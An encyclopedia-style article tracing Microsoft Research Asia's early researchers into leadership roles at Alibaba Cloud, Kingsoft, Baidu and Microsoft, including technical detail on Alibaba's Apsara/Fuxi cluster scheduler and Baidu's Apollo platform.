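# Microsoft Research Asia alumni in the leadership of Chinese technology and cloud companies

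## 1998 to 2007: the Beijing lab and the people it trained

Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) is a computer science laboratory that Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. Its scientists work on speech, vision, graphics, language and computer systems, and they publish at the same conferences as university researchers. Four people who joined near the start later ran businesses that were important to AI. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud, Zhang Hongjiang led the software company Kingsoft and its cloud company, Ya-Qin Zhang (Zhang Yaqin in Chinese) was president of the search company Baidu, and Harry Shum (Shen Xiangyang) led Microsoft's own AI and Research group. Chinese journalists often call the lab a Whampoa Academy, after the military school that trained many of China's commanders in the 1920s. But these four owe at most part of their training to the lab, since most of them already had careers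 when they arrived and some held other jobs at Microsoft before they moved to a Chinese company.

### Founding and directors

Microsoft (1998) announced the lab as Microsoft Research China, with five employees, a plan to reach 100 and a budget of about $80 million over six years. Bill Gates made the decision to open it, according to *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang Jingjing, 2016), a long feature in the Chinese magazine *People* that draws on interviews with the founders. In a popular story, Gates made up his mind on the flight home after speaking to students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though Wang Jingjing names nobody who was on the plane. Publicly, Microsoft (1998) cited the fast-growing Chinese market for personal computers and the number of scientists in Beijing.

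Accounts disagree about the founding day. Microsoft dated its announcement 4 November 1998, but Wang Jingjing puts the opening ceremony on 5 November (a photo caption in the same article has the 15th, probably a slip). Beijing is sixteen hours ahead of Redmond in November, so a daytime ceremony on the 5th would fall on the 4th at Microsoft's headquarters. This may fully explain the difference, although Microsoft's announcement carries a Beijing dateline. Microsoft gives 2001 as the year of the lab's renaming in a timeline of its Chinese operations. Microsoft (2001) was still using the old name on 17 October, so the change must have come in the last weeks of that year.

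Microsoft chose Kai-Fu Lee to build the lab. Lee was a speech-recognition scientist who had worked at Apple and was then a vice president at the computer maker SGI. Many of the Chinese scientists he approached in the United States turned him down, most often saying that the mainland had no environment for research. Ya-Qin Zhang, who ran a laboratory at the research company Sarnoff in New Jersey, told Lee by phone that he was willing to join, and his reputation drew others. Zhang Hongjiang, a video-search specialist at Hewlett-Packard in California, had wondered whether the lab was just a political gift from Gates to the Chinese government, but Ya-Qin Zhang visited him at home and persuaded him over a bottle of wine. Shum, already a Microsoft researcher in the United States, arrived in Beijing in January 1999.

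Wang Jian had a different background from the other three. He had a doctorate in psychology and came from Zhejiang University in 1999 to work on better ways of typing Chinese, according to *我所知道的张磊* ("The Zhang Lei I know"), Leiphone's October 2026 trade-press profile of another MSRA scientist.

Lee left in 2000, when Microsoft promoted him to a vice-presidency at headquarters. He later ran Google's research and development centre in China and then founded Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm. Ya-Qin Zhang directed the lab from 2000 to 2004 and Shum from 2004 to 2007, and both also left for larger jobs at Microsoft. The speech scientist Hsiao-Wuen Hon became the fourth director on 30 October 2007, according to Microsoft Research. He stayed until July 2021, when Lidong Zhou, a specialist in large distributed computer systems, took over (Liu, 2021, *Microsoft Research Asia Promotes Scientist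 Zhou Lidong to President*). Zhou still holds the post. Zhang Hongjiang was assistant managing director under Ya-Qin Zhang and was never director, although the English translation of Wang Jingjing's article describes him as one.

### How the lab worked

Microsoft funded the lab from its corporate budget, so researchers did not have to apply for grants. One early member remembered asking Lee for eight machines and getting immediate approval, while a former classmate who had become a professor in Hong Kong spent half a year on a grant application to buy one. Eric Chang, a senior director at the lab, told Microsoft that researchers at other companies can spend 30 to 80 per cent of their time looking for funds. Chang was praising his own employer, but the contrast with Chinese universities at the time was strong enough that several researchers gave up secure teaching posts.

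The managers were working scientists. Wen Jirong, then a junior researcher under Zhang Hongjiang and later a dean at Renmin University, dreaded their weekly one-to-one meetings. But Wen also thought these meetings were the reason the lab could do without quotas, because a manager who knew the details of the research could judge whether one paper in three years was worth more than many. Ya-Qin Zhang allowed researchers to submit papers only to the top five international conferences and journals in their field, and discouraged them from entering for Chinese prizes or for election to the Chinese academies. He feared that the domestic habit of counting indexed papers would produce second-rate work.

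Most of the staff were new PhDs from Chinese universities. After reading their theses, Shum told Zhang Hongjiang that he had felt like crying because such good students had written such bad papers. The papers opened with long passages that never reached the point, covered the experimental results only briefly and contained many English errors. Papers often went through dozens of revisions. Zhang Hongjiang once lost his temper with a student who had accepted all his corrections in Word without reading them.

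The results at SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics, are the usual evidence that this worked. Shum's group set out to match the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its members slept in the office before deadlines, and the lab kept five quilts there. Wang Jingjing reports that the lab had one paper at the conference in 2000, seven in 2003, which put it level with MIT at the top, and nine in 2005. Baining Guo, a graphics researcher whom Shum had hired from Intel, confirmed the 2005 count in Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* (2018), where he recalled the nine papers as a record for a single institution. The counts for 2000 and 2003 rest on Wang Jingjing's interviews, and the article is inconsistent about the size of the conference. It gives thirty or forty papers a year in one place, but implies about ninety in another by describing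 nine papers as a tenth of the total.

Even so, the rise is hard to explain away. Before 2000, Chinese scholars published fewer than 15 papers a year at all the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which sponsors SIGGRAPH. The record supports the claim that the lab trained graphics researchers under Shum, but it is not direct evidence of whether the lab taught anyone to run a cloud business.

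Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003) counted 72 MSRA technologies in the company's products after the lab's first five years, and two of the future executives led teams behind them. Zhang Hongjiang's team wrote AutoMovie, a feature of Windows Movie Maker that cut home videos automatically. The team had studied how amateurs film and found, for instance, that when a camera pans and then holds still, it is usually pointing at something interesting. The software picked out such shots, detected the beat in a piece of music and edited the footage to match. Wang Jian's team worked on handwriting for the Tablet PC. Its algorithms classified each pen stroke as writing or drawing, so that only writing went to the recognition engine. Both men therefore had practice negotiating with product groups on another continent, mostly by e-mail and video call.

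Microsoft's product side could put researchers under intense pressure. According to Leiphone, two MSRA teams competed in 2002 to supply face detection for Windows. Li Ziqing, an established authority whose system Gates had demonstrated in person, led one. Zhang Lei, barely a year out of his doctorate, led the other with a few helpers. Zhang Lei began by measuring the existing methods and found roughly one false face for every real one. He reasoned that users would mind a lamp post labelled as a face far more than a missed face, so he made false alarms the main measure and rewrote the code. After three months the false-alarm rate was down to 1 per cent and his team had won. Leiphone's account relies heavily on the memories of Zhang Lei and his admirers, so the margin of victory may be exaggerated.

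Interns did much of this work. By 2004 the lab had about 150 full-time researchers and 200 interns, and four years later Microsoft (2008) reported 350 employees and as many interns. Colin Huang, a student whom Zhang Lei supervised, later founded the shopping company Pinduoduo.

### Who counts as an alumnus

Microsoft had engineers in Beijing before it had a lab there. Its China Research and Development Center, which built products, employed 70 people in November 1998 and planned to double in size within about a year. Five years later, Microsoft set up the Advanced Technology Center, an engineering group inside MSRA, to turn the lab's research into products, and planned to add 80 engineers and developers in the first year (Microsoft, 2003). In 2006 the company made the lab and the center the basis of a much larger Asia-Pacific R&D Group. Someone who came from Microsoft in Beijing may therefore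 have been a research scientist or an engineer who wrote product code and never published a paper. Other Microsoft alumni came from its offices in the United States.

An episode at the phone maker Xiaomi shows how easily these groups are confused. At Xiaomi's annual meeting in about 2013, Zhang Hongjiang asked the audience who had worked at the Advanced Technology Center. Forty-three people raised their hands, many of whom he had recruited from the United States. They were engineers from the center, so their number is evidence of Microsoft's engineering presence in Beijing and of Zhang Hongjiang's skill at hiring. Wang Jingjing takes it as proof that the lab supplied talent to industry, but how many of the 43 had done research at MSRA is unknown.

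The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Ya-Qin Zhang*, lists his time at Microsoft as a single span from 1998 to 2014, but he spent about five of those years at the lab. From 2004 he worked at headquarters on software for phones, cars and televisions, and then returned to China to build the R&D group. He is more likely to have learned what he knew in 2014 about running a large business in those later years than at the lab. The lab's influence is easier to identify in Wang Jian's career, because he went straight from there to Alibaba.

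The table lists the best-known names. Southeast University's *Executive vice-president of Microsoft Research Asia Visited SEU* confirms Rui Yong's post at the lab. Microsoft Research's *微软亚洲研究院院友会* (2024), the lab's alumni association page, gives Lee's current post.

| Person | Post at the lab | Company post | Years in company post | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee | Director, 1998–2000 | Sinovation Ventures, chairman and chief executive | In post January 2026 | Wang Jingjing; Microsoft Research |
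| Ya-Qin Zhang | Director, 2000–2004 | Baidu, president | 2014–2019 | Microsoft; World Economic Forum |
| Harry Shum | Director, 2004–2007 | Microsoft, executive vice president | From 2013 | Wang Jingjing; Leiphone; Microsoft |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Assistant managing director (2003) | Kingsoft, chief executive | From about 2011, in post 2016 | Microsoft; company post from Wang Jingjing |
| Wang Jian | Research manager (2003), later deputy head | Alibaba, chief technology officer; founder of Alibaba Cloud | From 2008 | Microsoft; Wang Jingjing; Leiphone |
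| Wang Haifeng | Researcher in language processing | Baidu, later chief technology officer | From 2010 | Lab post from Wang Jingjing; company post from common report |
| Rui Yong | Executive vice-president (2015) | Lenovo, chief technology officer | From 2016 | Lab post from Southeast University; company post from common report |
| Ma Wei-Ying | Assistant managing director | ByteDance, head of its AI Lab | 2017–2020 | Common report |
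| Lin Bin | None known | Xiaomi, president | In post 2016 | Wang Jingjing |

Entries marked "common report" have no company or university page to support them, and their dates are approximate. Lin Bin's inclusion is the most doubtful. Wang Jingjing lists him among the lab's graduates but doesn't mention any post he held there, and he may belong with the engineers. Wang Haifeng certainly worked at the lab. At his interview, he asked who else was studying language processing and was told that nobody was, and he ended up deriving formulas at a whiteboard with Lee.

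The evidence for larger claims about the alumni is weaker. In 2016 Wang Jingjing wrote that the lab had trained more than 4,800 interns, that more than 500 people from the lab worked at large Chinese technology companies and that more than 100 taught at leading universities. Wang does not say who counted them. The intern figure probably came from Microsoft, since Microsoft (2014) gave a figure of more than 4,500. The figure of 500 is less reliable, because Wang applies it to everyone who had left the lab at one point, near the start of the article, and only to interns near the end. If it covers only interns, about one in ten of them worked at a large Chinese technology company.

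That is a respectable share, but it is far below the claim Guo repeated in 2018, with the words "some say", that over half of China's technology leaders came from MSRA. Microsoft Research put the number of alumni at around 7,000 that year, but its alumni association admits former interns and visiting scholars as well as staff, so a student who spent one summer there counts the same as Wang Jian, who stayed nine years.

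### What people could take with them

A lab alumnus could bring a company a technical idea, a way of working, or a network of people to hire, and showing each one takes a different kind of evidence.

If a company's technical idea came from the lab, something at the lab should resemble what the company later built. Wang Jian has described one possible example. He told *People* that a data group at MSRA received more information from users' computers than it could process and had to throw some away, and that this taught him how much data mattered. That lesson could plausibly have led to a cloud company, but Wang was recalling it in 2016, when Alibaba Cloud was already a success, so hindsight may have shaped his account.

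Ways of working are harder to trace to MSRA, because the lab did not invent most of its own. Microsoft had modelled its research arm on Carnegie Mellon University, and Ya-Qin Zhang had run a laboratory before he came to Beijing. Better evidence of the lab's influence than general talk about excellence or freedom would be a specific practice, such as the rule on where to publish or the use of a separate engineering team to move research into products. People did come to copy the lab. He Xiaofei, a former intern who had become head of research at the ride-hailing company Didi, went to see Lee in April 2016 to ask how he had set it up.

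The alumni association dates from November 2016, with Shum as president, Lee and Ya-Qin Zhang as honorary presidents, and Zhang Hongjiang and Hon on its committee. Hiring is stronger evidence of professional ties than membership, which shows only that they stayed in touch. In 2013, when Shum had to rescue Microsoft's search engine Bing, he phoned Zhang Lei, whose team had beaten one of Shum's own in the face-detection contest eleven years earlier.

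## From 2008: Wang Jian, Zhang Hongjiang and the building of two clouds

Wang Jian left MSRA for the online retailer Alibaba in 2008, and Zhang Hongjiang left Microsoft for Kingsoft about three years later. Each then built a cloud computing business, which rents out computing power and storage over the internet from large shared data centres. Alibaba Cloud became the largest in China, while Kingsoft Cloud has stayed much smaller.

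### Why they left

Their reasons for leaving had more to do with Microsoft than with the lab. Many people could not understand Wang Jian's decision in 2008, when MSRA was at its height. He told Wang Jingjing he had noticed that in a speech Bill Gates, who retired that year, came back to Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, whenever he talked about the internet. Wang Jian concluded that a software company would find it very hard to become an internet company.

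Zhang Hongjiang was by then chief technology officer of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific R&D Group, so he worried about products. Chinese users searched with Baidu rather than Microsoft's Bing, and chatted on Tencent's QQ rather than Microsoft's MSN. Zhang was so loyal to MSN that he opened his first QQ account only to access Tencent's microblog. Then a young engineer, Yang Yongzhi, left and made the Dolphin Browser, which did very well overseas. Zhang asked himself what Yang could have achieved by staying, and had no good answer. When Zhang Hongjiang resigned, Ya-Qin Zhang told him he knew he could not keep him.

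Both men were speaking in 2016, after Microsoft had lost the smartphone market, and hindsight may have sharpened their accounts. But there were already signs of trouble in 2009, when sales of personal computers fell and Microsoft laid off 5,000 people, its first cuts on that scale.

### Wang Jian's titles and dates

Wang Jian comes from Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. According to *Wang Jian Has His Head in the Cloud*, a profile on Alibaba's news site Alizila, he studied psychology as an undergraduate because he thought it would help him become a writer. He discovered programming in graduate school. Alizila says his doctorate was in engineering, while Leiphone says it was in psychology. Both could be right if the subject was engineering psychology, the study of how people use machines, which would fit his later work on pens and typing. He taught at Zhejiang University for several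 years before his nine years at Microsoft.

Alizila, Alibaba's own site, gives Wang Jian's last title at the lab as assistant managing director, while Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, gives it as executive vice president. These are probably two translations of one Chinese title. The disagreement over his first title at Alibaba matters more. Wang Jingjing writes that he arrived in 2008 as chief technology officer, but by common report he arrived as chief architect and became chief technology officer only in 2012. Alizila's profile, which dates from some time after July 2011, confirms the year he arrived but mentions neither title. It calls him president of Alibaba Cloud, in charge of the technology infrastructure for the whole group. Alizila would be unlikely to omit the title of chief technology officer if he had held it, so the common report is more likely to be right.

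Yicai Global dates the founding of Alibaba Cloud to September 2009. Wang Jian ran it until 2013.

### How Apsara works

Alibaba's engineers wrote the first line of code for Apsara in 2009, according to the timeline in *阿里云发布飞天2.0云计算操作系统*, an article on the launch of Apsara 2.0. Apsara (Feitian in Chinese) is the software that runs thousands of ordinary servers as one computer. Its main parts have names from Chinese mythology. Pangu is the file system, Fuxi distributes the work, and Nuwa is a directory through which the other programs find each other.

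The file system keeps three copies of all data, according to a technical article on besthub.dev. If a disk or server fails, two copies remain and the system can make a third.

Fuxi is the best documented part because Zhang, Li and colleagues published its design in *Fuxi* (2014). A user submits a job to a central program, FuxiMaster, which picks a server and starts a manager there for that job. The manager works out how much processing power and memory the job needs and where its data are stored, then sends FuxiMaster a request. FuxiMaster grants whatever requested capacity is free. The manager starts workers on the servers with that capacity and returns it when the workers finish.

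With hundreds of thousands of tasks, each lasting some tens of seconds, the free capacity changes tens of thousands of times a second, too often for FuxiMaster to recompute the whole plan each time. So a manager makes its request only once. If it requests ten units, each of one processor core and 2 gigabytes of memory, and eight are free, FuxiMaster grants those eight and queues the other two until another job releases capacity. When a server becomes free, FuxiMaster considers only the jobs waiting for that server, for its rack or for any server in the cluster. Jobs with the highest priority go first. Among jobs of equal priority, FuxiMaster favors those that requested that particular server, usually because their data are there.

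In a cluster of this size, some machine is nearly always broken, so FuxiMaster runs as two copies, one in charge and one in reserve. If the first crashes, the reserve reads a short record of the jobs and collects everything else from the servers and managers while the work continues. Servers that are faulty but still running cause more trouble. If a piece of work fails on a server, its manager will not send that piece there again. After several such failures the whole task avoids the server, and if different jobs report the same server, FuxiMaster withdraws it from use. When about 90 per cent of the pieces are done and one is taking several times longer than average, the manager starts a duplicate on another server.

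### Hadoop and the opposition

The alternative to writing all this was Hadoop, a free open-source system that already stored and processed data across large clusters. Alibaba also used Hadoop, and for some years it ran the two platforms side by side. A besthub.dev article on Alibaba's data systems calls them YunTi 1 (Hadoop) and YunTi 2 (Apsara).

Wang Jingjing writes that Alibaba Cloud was always controversial inside the company, but doesn't name its opponents or give their arguments. Outsiders' doubts are better documented. TechNode recalled in 2023 that Baidu's founder, Robin Li, dismissed cloud computing as "old wine in a new bottle" at a conference in 2010, and that Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, was no more enthusiastic. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told the same audience that Alibaba would cease to exist if it did not develop its own cloud computing.

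Jack Ma also called Wang Jian a "crazy guy" over a different project, an operating system for phones. About 1,200 Alibaba Cloud employees worked on it before its launch in July 2011, and at the time of Alizila's profile only one manufacturer was making a phone that used it. Wang Jian was therefore asking Alibaba to back two large gambles at once, which may explain some of the opposition.

The early version of Hadoop was hard to scale because a single master program controlled the whole cluster. Yahoo, one of its biggest users, reported that it ran no Hadoop cluster of more than 4,000 machines. In 2013 Alibaba set out to run Apsara on 5,000. According to besthub.dev, its engineers expanded it from 1,500 machines to that size in 48 days, and then cut the power to a whole machine room as a drill.

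Alibaba Cloud's *Approaching Fuxi, talking about the scheduling and performance optimization of 5000-node cluster*, one engineer's account, describes problems in scaling to 5,000 nodes. Every server and every job manager queried FuxiMaster once a second. This had done no harm on a small cluster, but on the large one the messages piled up, and jobs slowed down once more than 1,000 were running. The engineers changed the programs to wait longer whenever a query timed out. They also found that when FuxiMaster restarted after a crash, it read its record of the jobs and then wrote the same record back unchanged. Removing the unnecessary write cut the time spent handling the record from 70 seconds to 18.

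### The 2013 test

The engineers then sorted 100 terabytes of data, a standard test for large clusters. Sorting is demanding because each machine has to send records to all the others. The table compares the result with two earlier ones that Zhuo Zhang and colleagues list. The last column is the speed divided by the number of machines.

| System | Machines | Data sorted | Time | Terabytes per minute | Gigabytes per minute per machine |
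|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Fuxi (2013) | 5,000 | 100 TB | 2,538 seconds | 2.36 | 0.47 |
| Yahoo, Hadoop (2012) | 2,100 | 102.5 TB | 4,328 seconds | 1.42 | 0.68 |
| University of California, San Diego (2011) | 52 | 100 TB | 6,395 seconds | 0.94 | 18.0 |

Alibaba beat Yahoo's record by 66.5 per cent, but it used more than twice as many machines, and each did less work than one of Yahoo's. The comparison per machine is a little unfair to Alibaba, since fixed overheads such as starting the workers take up more of the time when the same data is spread over more servers. Even so, the San Diego group reached 40 per cent of Alibaba's speed with about a hundredth of the machines. The test is good evidence that Apsara could coordinate 5,000 servers on one job, but poor evidence that it was more efficient than Hadoop.

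Some accounts, including the engineer's, give 30 minutes for the 100 terabytes. The paper's figure comes to just over 42 minutes and is published with the hardware and method, so it is the one to use.

Zhuo Zhang and colleagues tested recovery on a smaller cluster of 300 machines. They shut down two servers, corrupted the disks of two more and slowed down another eleven, 5 per cent of the total. The job took 1,662 seconds instead of 1,437, or about 16 per cent longer. With roughly twice as many faults it took 1,762 seconds. The paper reports this as a 19.6 per cent slowdown, but the times it lists give nearly 23 per cent. Shutting down the server that ran FuxiMaster added only another 13 seconds.

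In a further trial with 1,000 jobs running at once, FuxiMaster allocated more than 90 per cent of the cluster's processors and memory. But the jobs used about 40 per cent of the memory and under 10 per cent of the processing power, partly because users asked for more than they needed and the trial jobs did little calculation.

The result settled the argument inside Alibaba. The company moved its data work from Hadoop to Apsara in a project called Moon Landing, which it finished in 2015.

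### Was any of this from the lab?

Wang Jian's own evidence that his MSRA experience carried over to his later work is his story about the lab's surplus of user data. Alizila lists large-scale data processing among the subjects he worked on at Microsoft, which gives the story some support. He also said his belief in doing things nobody had done before came from the lab.

But Alibaba had strong reasons of its own to build a cloud, and would have had them even if Wang Jian had never worked in Beijing. It reportedly ran on IBM servers, Oracle databases and EMC storage, and its bills rose each year as traffic grew. By 2014 it was logging hundreds of terabytes a day. GeekWire, following Bloomberg, traced Alibaba Cloud to the computing power needed for millions of online shopping transactions.

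Need cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Baidu and Tencent also had enormous traffic, and their founders were unimpressed by the cloud in 2010. Alibaba also needed someone who believed in the cloud early, and it had Wang Jian. The lab may well have helped to form that belief, but the only source for this is Wang himself.

The software shows less of a link to MSRA. Wang Jian is not one of the Fuxi paper's six authors, and his best-known projects at MSRA were about pens and typing. The paper compares the way Fuxi describes a job to Dryad, a Microsoft system, but Dryad came from Microsoft's researchers in Silicon Valley, who had published it in 2007. The paper also compares Fuxi with Yarn, the later version of Hadoop's scheduler, and with Google's system. Apsara's engineers were drawing on ideas shared across the field.

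### Zhang Hongjiang at Kingsoft

Kingsoft was a Beijing software company best known for its office programs and games. According to common reports, Zhang Hongjiang became its chief executive in late 2011, the company set up Kingsoft Cloud in 2012, and he retired at the end of 2016. SCAI's *Dr Hong Jiang Zhang*, a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, credits him as founder and chief executive of Kingsoft Cloud. The cloud company reportedly listed on Nasdaq in May 2020 and raised about $510 million. Zhang had left more than three years earlier, so the listing is only indirect evidence of how well he ran the company.

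Zhang's remarks suggest that little of his lab experience carried over to Kingsoft. He told Wang Jingjing that most of what he did there was new to him. He spent days going through quarterly budgets line by line, and missed the lab, where nobody had worked to such targets. He could also have learned management outside the lab. SCAI lists him as managing director of the Advanced Technology Center and chief technology officer of the R&D group, and both jobs were closer to running a software company than research was.

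Zhang's contacts are a better candidate. Lei Jun, Kingsoft's chairman, had also founded Xiaomi, where many of Zhang's recruits from the center had gone to work. The number of his old colleagues who joined Kingsoft Cloud is unknown.

### Alibaba since 2023

Alibaba Cloud's annual revenue growth fell from 92.5 per cent in 2018 to 7.3 per cent in 2022. In December 2022 an Alibaba Cloud outage lasting more than twelve hours took down government and media websites in Hong Kong and Macao. A few months later TechNode, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Wang Jian was returning to take an important role. Alibaba did not confirm the report, and in July 2023 the Zhejiang government appointed him director of Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, so any return is unlikely to have been full-time.

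Zhou Jingren did more for Alibaba's AI than any other former Microsoft employee. He spent four years at Microsoft as a database researcher and almost seven as a manager working on big data, according to GeekWire, and became a vice president at Alibaba in June 2015. DoNews's *传阿里首席科学家周靖人将离职* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the year as 2016, perhaps because Alibaba Cloud made him its chief scientist that year. Zhou later built the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of large language models.

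No account of Zhou Jingren's career places him on the staff of MSRA, so he does not count as a lab alumnus, but he did work with people from the lab. *Apollo* (Boutin, Ekanayake and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote with Lidong Zhou, later MSRA's director, and others, describes a scheduler for Microsoft's own clusters. The scheduler is unrelated to Baidu's self-driving platform of the same name and did much the same job as Fuxi. Zhou Jingren therefore brought Alibaba very relevant experience, but he gained it in Microsoft's big-data business, and Apsara had already passed its test by the time he arrived.

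Zhou's position changed three times in 2026. In March the technical head of Qwen, Lin Junyang, resigned, and Zhou took over the models directly. On 8 April he became the group's chief AI architect. On 8 June Alibaba put his model division into a new unit, Token Foundry, under Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. The company also made Zhou chief scientist of the whole group and asked him to set up an institute for long-range AI research. 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) reported these changes as Alibaba's announcement, and Chen's *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (2026) also reported the new unit.

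Within a week there were rumours that Zhou had resigned. Alibaba denied them, according to TrueView's DoNews commentary *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), and he appeared as chief scientist at a conference in Shanghai on 10 September. TrueView argues that he gained titles while losing power, which seems fair, since he no longer runs the model team. In Osawa's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*, two employees say that Alibaba put Dayiheng Liu, one of its senior researchers, in charge of the Qwen models in September. Zhou had presented seven new models at the company's Apsara Conference in 2025, but he was not on the programme a year later.

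At that 2026 conference, Eddie Wu described a three-part strategy of models, chips and cloud infrastructure. Alibaba's chip subsidiary showed the Zhenwu V900, which has three times the computing performance of its predecessor, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Jessie Wu, 2026) notes that the chip can both train and run models. Alibaba Cloud also plans to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

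Some of Wang Jian's project survives under the new strategy. *FuxiShuffle* (2026), a paper from Alibaba Cloud's engineers, is about the stage of a job when machines exchange intermediate results, which is also the step that makes sorting hard. The engineers found that existing methods poorly handled sudden changes in load and failures on their largest clusters, and wrote a new service to replace them.

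## 2014 to 2020: Ya-Qin Zhang at Baidu and Harry Shum at Microsoft

Ya-Qin Zhang and Harry Shum directed MSRA one after the other, and both later held senior posts at companies that were making AI central to their strategy. Zhang was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019, having left the lab ten years before he joined the company. Shum ran Microsoft's AI and Research group from September 2016 to November 2019, having left the lab nine years before he took charge of the group. Much of Shum's new group came to him when Qi Lu, a Microsoft executive who did not come from the lab, left the company. Less than four months later, Lu was running operations at Baidu, where Zhang was president.

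### Zhang's job at Baidu

In 2014, Baidu appointed Zhang president in charge of new business, reporting to Robin Li, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive. The post was narrower than the title "president" suggests, because Baidu's main business was search. In his previous job, Zhang led more than 3,000 Microsoft scientists and engineers across Asia.

Baidu had several reasons to want Zhang. At Microsoft he had long argued that China could become a leading market for cloud computing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Poaching of Microsoft's top China executive a coup for Baidu*, and Baidu already had a personal storage service with nearly 200 million users. Many of his former colleagues held senior posts at Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Ricky Lai, a stock analyst, told the newspaper that Baidu seemed to be strengthening its management as it entered new markets.

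Zhang began his five years at Baidu with finance, education and overseas expansion, and in his last two years worked on cloud computing, chips, quantum computing and selling AI to businesses, according to China Daily's *On the move* (2019). Tsinghua University's profile of him lists his divisions as self-driving cars, cloud computing, emerging business and technology, but doesn't give dates for each. The Committee of 100, a Chinese-American organisation to which he belongs, adds marketing, government relations and global operations. Profiles of this kind usually start from the subject's own CV, so China Daily's sequence is more useful. By its account, most of his AI work came after 2016, when Baidu had already been investing in AI for several years.

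### AI, big data and cloud

Zhang's best-known contribution was a plan that Baidu called ABC, for AI, big data and cloud. He gave the main speech at the first ABC Summit in Beijing on 30 November 2016, where Baidu launched Tianzhi, a cloud platform that let businesses rent AI software along with the machines to run it on. Tianzhi had three layers, for perception, machine learning and deep learning, according to China Daily's *Baidu launches AI platform to further expand cloud usage* (2016).

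The three parts of ABC depended on each other. People searching, shopping and using maps on their phones produced huge amounts of data, and Zhang said nobody had fully used most of it. Large data centres supplied the computing power to process it. "With big data and super computing power, AI is the next step," he told Shine, a Shanghai news site. At the 2017 summit he divided the history of the cloud into a first period of building infrastructure and offering mass services, and a second that would combine the cloud with data and AI (Song, 2017, *Baidu 'inspiring' traditional industries with jolt of tech*).

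The plan also suited Baidu's weak position. Alibaba had started its cloud business years earlier and was much larger, so Baidu was unlikely to win by competing on the price of basic storage and computing. Zhang said in 2018 that he had no interest in a price war and didn't focus too much on revenue. He told Dai, "We don't aim for the biggest," and promised customers "the most intelligent cloud" (*In the race for cloud services, Baidu counts on AI*). The strategy was sensible, but it was also convenient for Zhang to play down size, since Baidu's cloud was the smallest of those run by the three big internet companies.

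Dai quoted a Deutsche Bank forecast that Baidu's cloud revenue would reach 4 billion yuan by 2020, about 10 per cent of the forecast for Alibaba and 14 per cent of that for Tencent. Baidu's annual filings reportedly show cloud revenue of roughly 3 billion yuan in 2018, 6.4 billion in 2019 and 9.2 billion in 2020. If the bank and the company counted the same services, Baidu passed the forecast a year early and more than doubled it by 2020. Alibaba Cloud also beat the bank's forecast for it, with reported revenue of around 56 billion yuan in 2020, so Baidu's cloud business was still only about a sixth as large.

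Zhang deserves some credit for the growth of Baidu's AI cloud business up to 2019. Its later growth owes more to his successors and to demand for large language models. In the second quarter of 2025 the business reportedly took in 6.5 billion yuan, more than twice its revenue for all of 2018.

His belief in the cloud may have come from Microsoft, but probably not from MSRA, because he left the lab before any large company was selling cloud computing as a general service. The Committee of 100 credits him with organising the launch in China of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which happened while he was a senior business executive.

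### Apollo

Baidu began working on self-driving cars in 2013, the year before Zhang arrived, and put its first driverless car on a Beijing road in 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *“China’s Google” is becoming more like Microsoft*. In April 2017, Baidu announced Apollo, its open platform for self-driving cars.

Baidu published Apollo's software for anyone to use and change, whereas carmakers usually keep their technology private. The platform consists of a reference vehicle, reference hardware, the open software and a set of cloud services. A company starts with a car whose steering, brakes and accelerator a computer can control, and adds the sensors that Baidu specifies, such as cameras, radar and laser scanners. Many times a second, the software finds the car's position on a detailed map, detects nearby vehicles and people, predicts where they will go, plans a path and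 sends commands to the steering and brakes. The cloud services supply the maps and a simulator where engineers can test changes before trying them on a road.

The first release did much less than this. A person had to drive a route in a closed area, and the car recorded and repeated it. Baidu added perception and planning in later versions.

Osborne Clarke's *Microsoft joins autonomous driving alliance Apollo* quotes Lu, by then Baidu's chief operating officer, comparing Apollo to Android, the phone software that Google gives to manufacturers. The comparison helps explain why Baidu would give the code away. If many carmakers adopted Apollo, Baidu would have more customers for its maps and cloud services, and partners would improve the software at their own expense. TaaS News' *Baidu And Microsoft Join Forces To Advance Autonomous Driving* reported that more than 50 companies had joined by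 July 2017, including the parts makers Bosch and Continental, the mapping company TomTom and the ride-hailing company Grab. Zhang later chaired the alliance, which grew to more than 200 partners by the Committee of 100's count. Some of these companies may have done little more than sign up.

On 18 July 2017 Microsoft joined the alliance and agreed to provide Azure to Apollo's users outside China (Microsoft, 2017). Zhang said this would give them a secure public cloud without their having to build one. Baidu gave up some possible cloud revenue abroad but did not have to pay for data centres there. Zhang's old ties to Microsoft may have helped, but nobody has reported who negotiated the deal, and Lu's contacts there were more recent, as he had left Microsoft only ten months earlier.

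Apollo's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, grew large only after Zhang had left. By the end of October 2025, it was reportedly giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, most of them in Chinese cities.

### Who turned Baidu towards AI

Zhang was one of several people who could claim to have made Baidu an AI company. The table lists when each arrived and what each was responsible for. The departure dates of Andrew Ng and Lu, and most of the details about Wang Haifeng and Wang Jingdong, are given as commonly reported.

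| Person | Years at Baidu | Responsibility | On the staff of MSRA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li | From 2000 | Founder and chief executive | No |
| Wang Haifeng | From 2010 | Language technology, then the AI Group; chief technology officer from 2019 | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | 2014–2017 | Chief scientist and head of Baidu Research | No |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | 2014–2019 | New business, later cloud and chips | Yes |
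| Qi Lu | Chief operating officer, 2017–2018 | All business units | No |
| Wang Jingdong | From 2021 | Computer vision | Yes |

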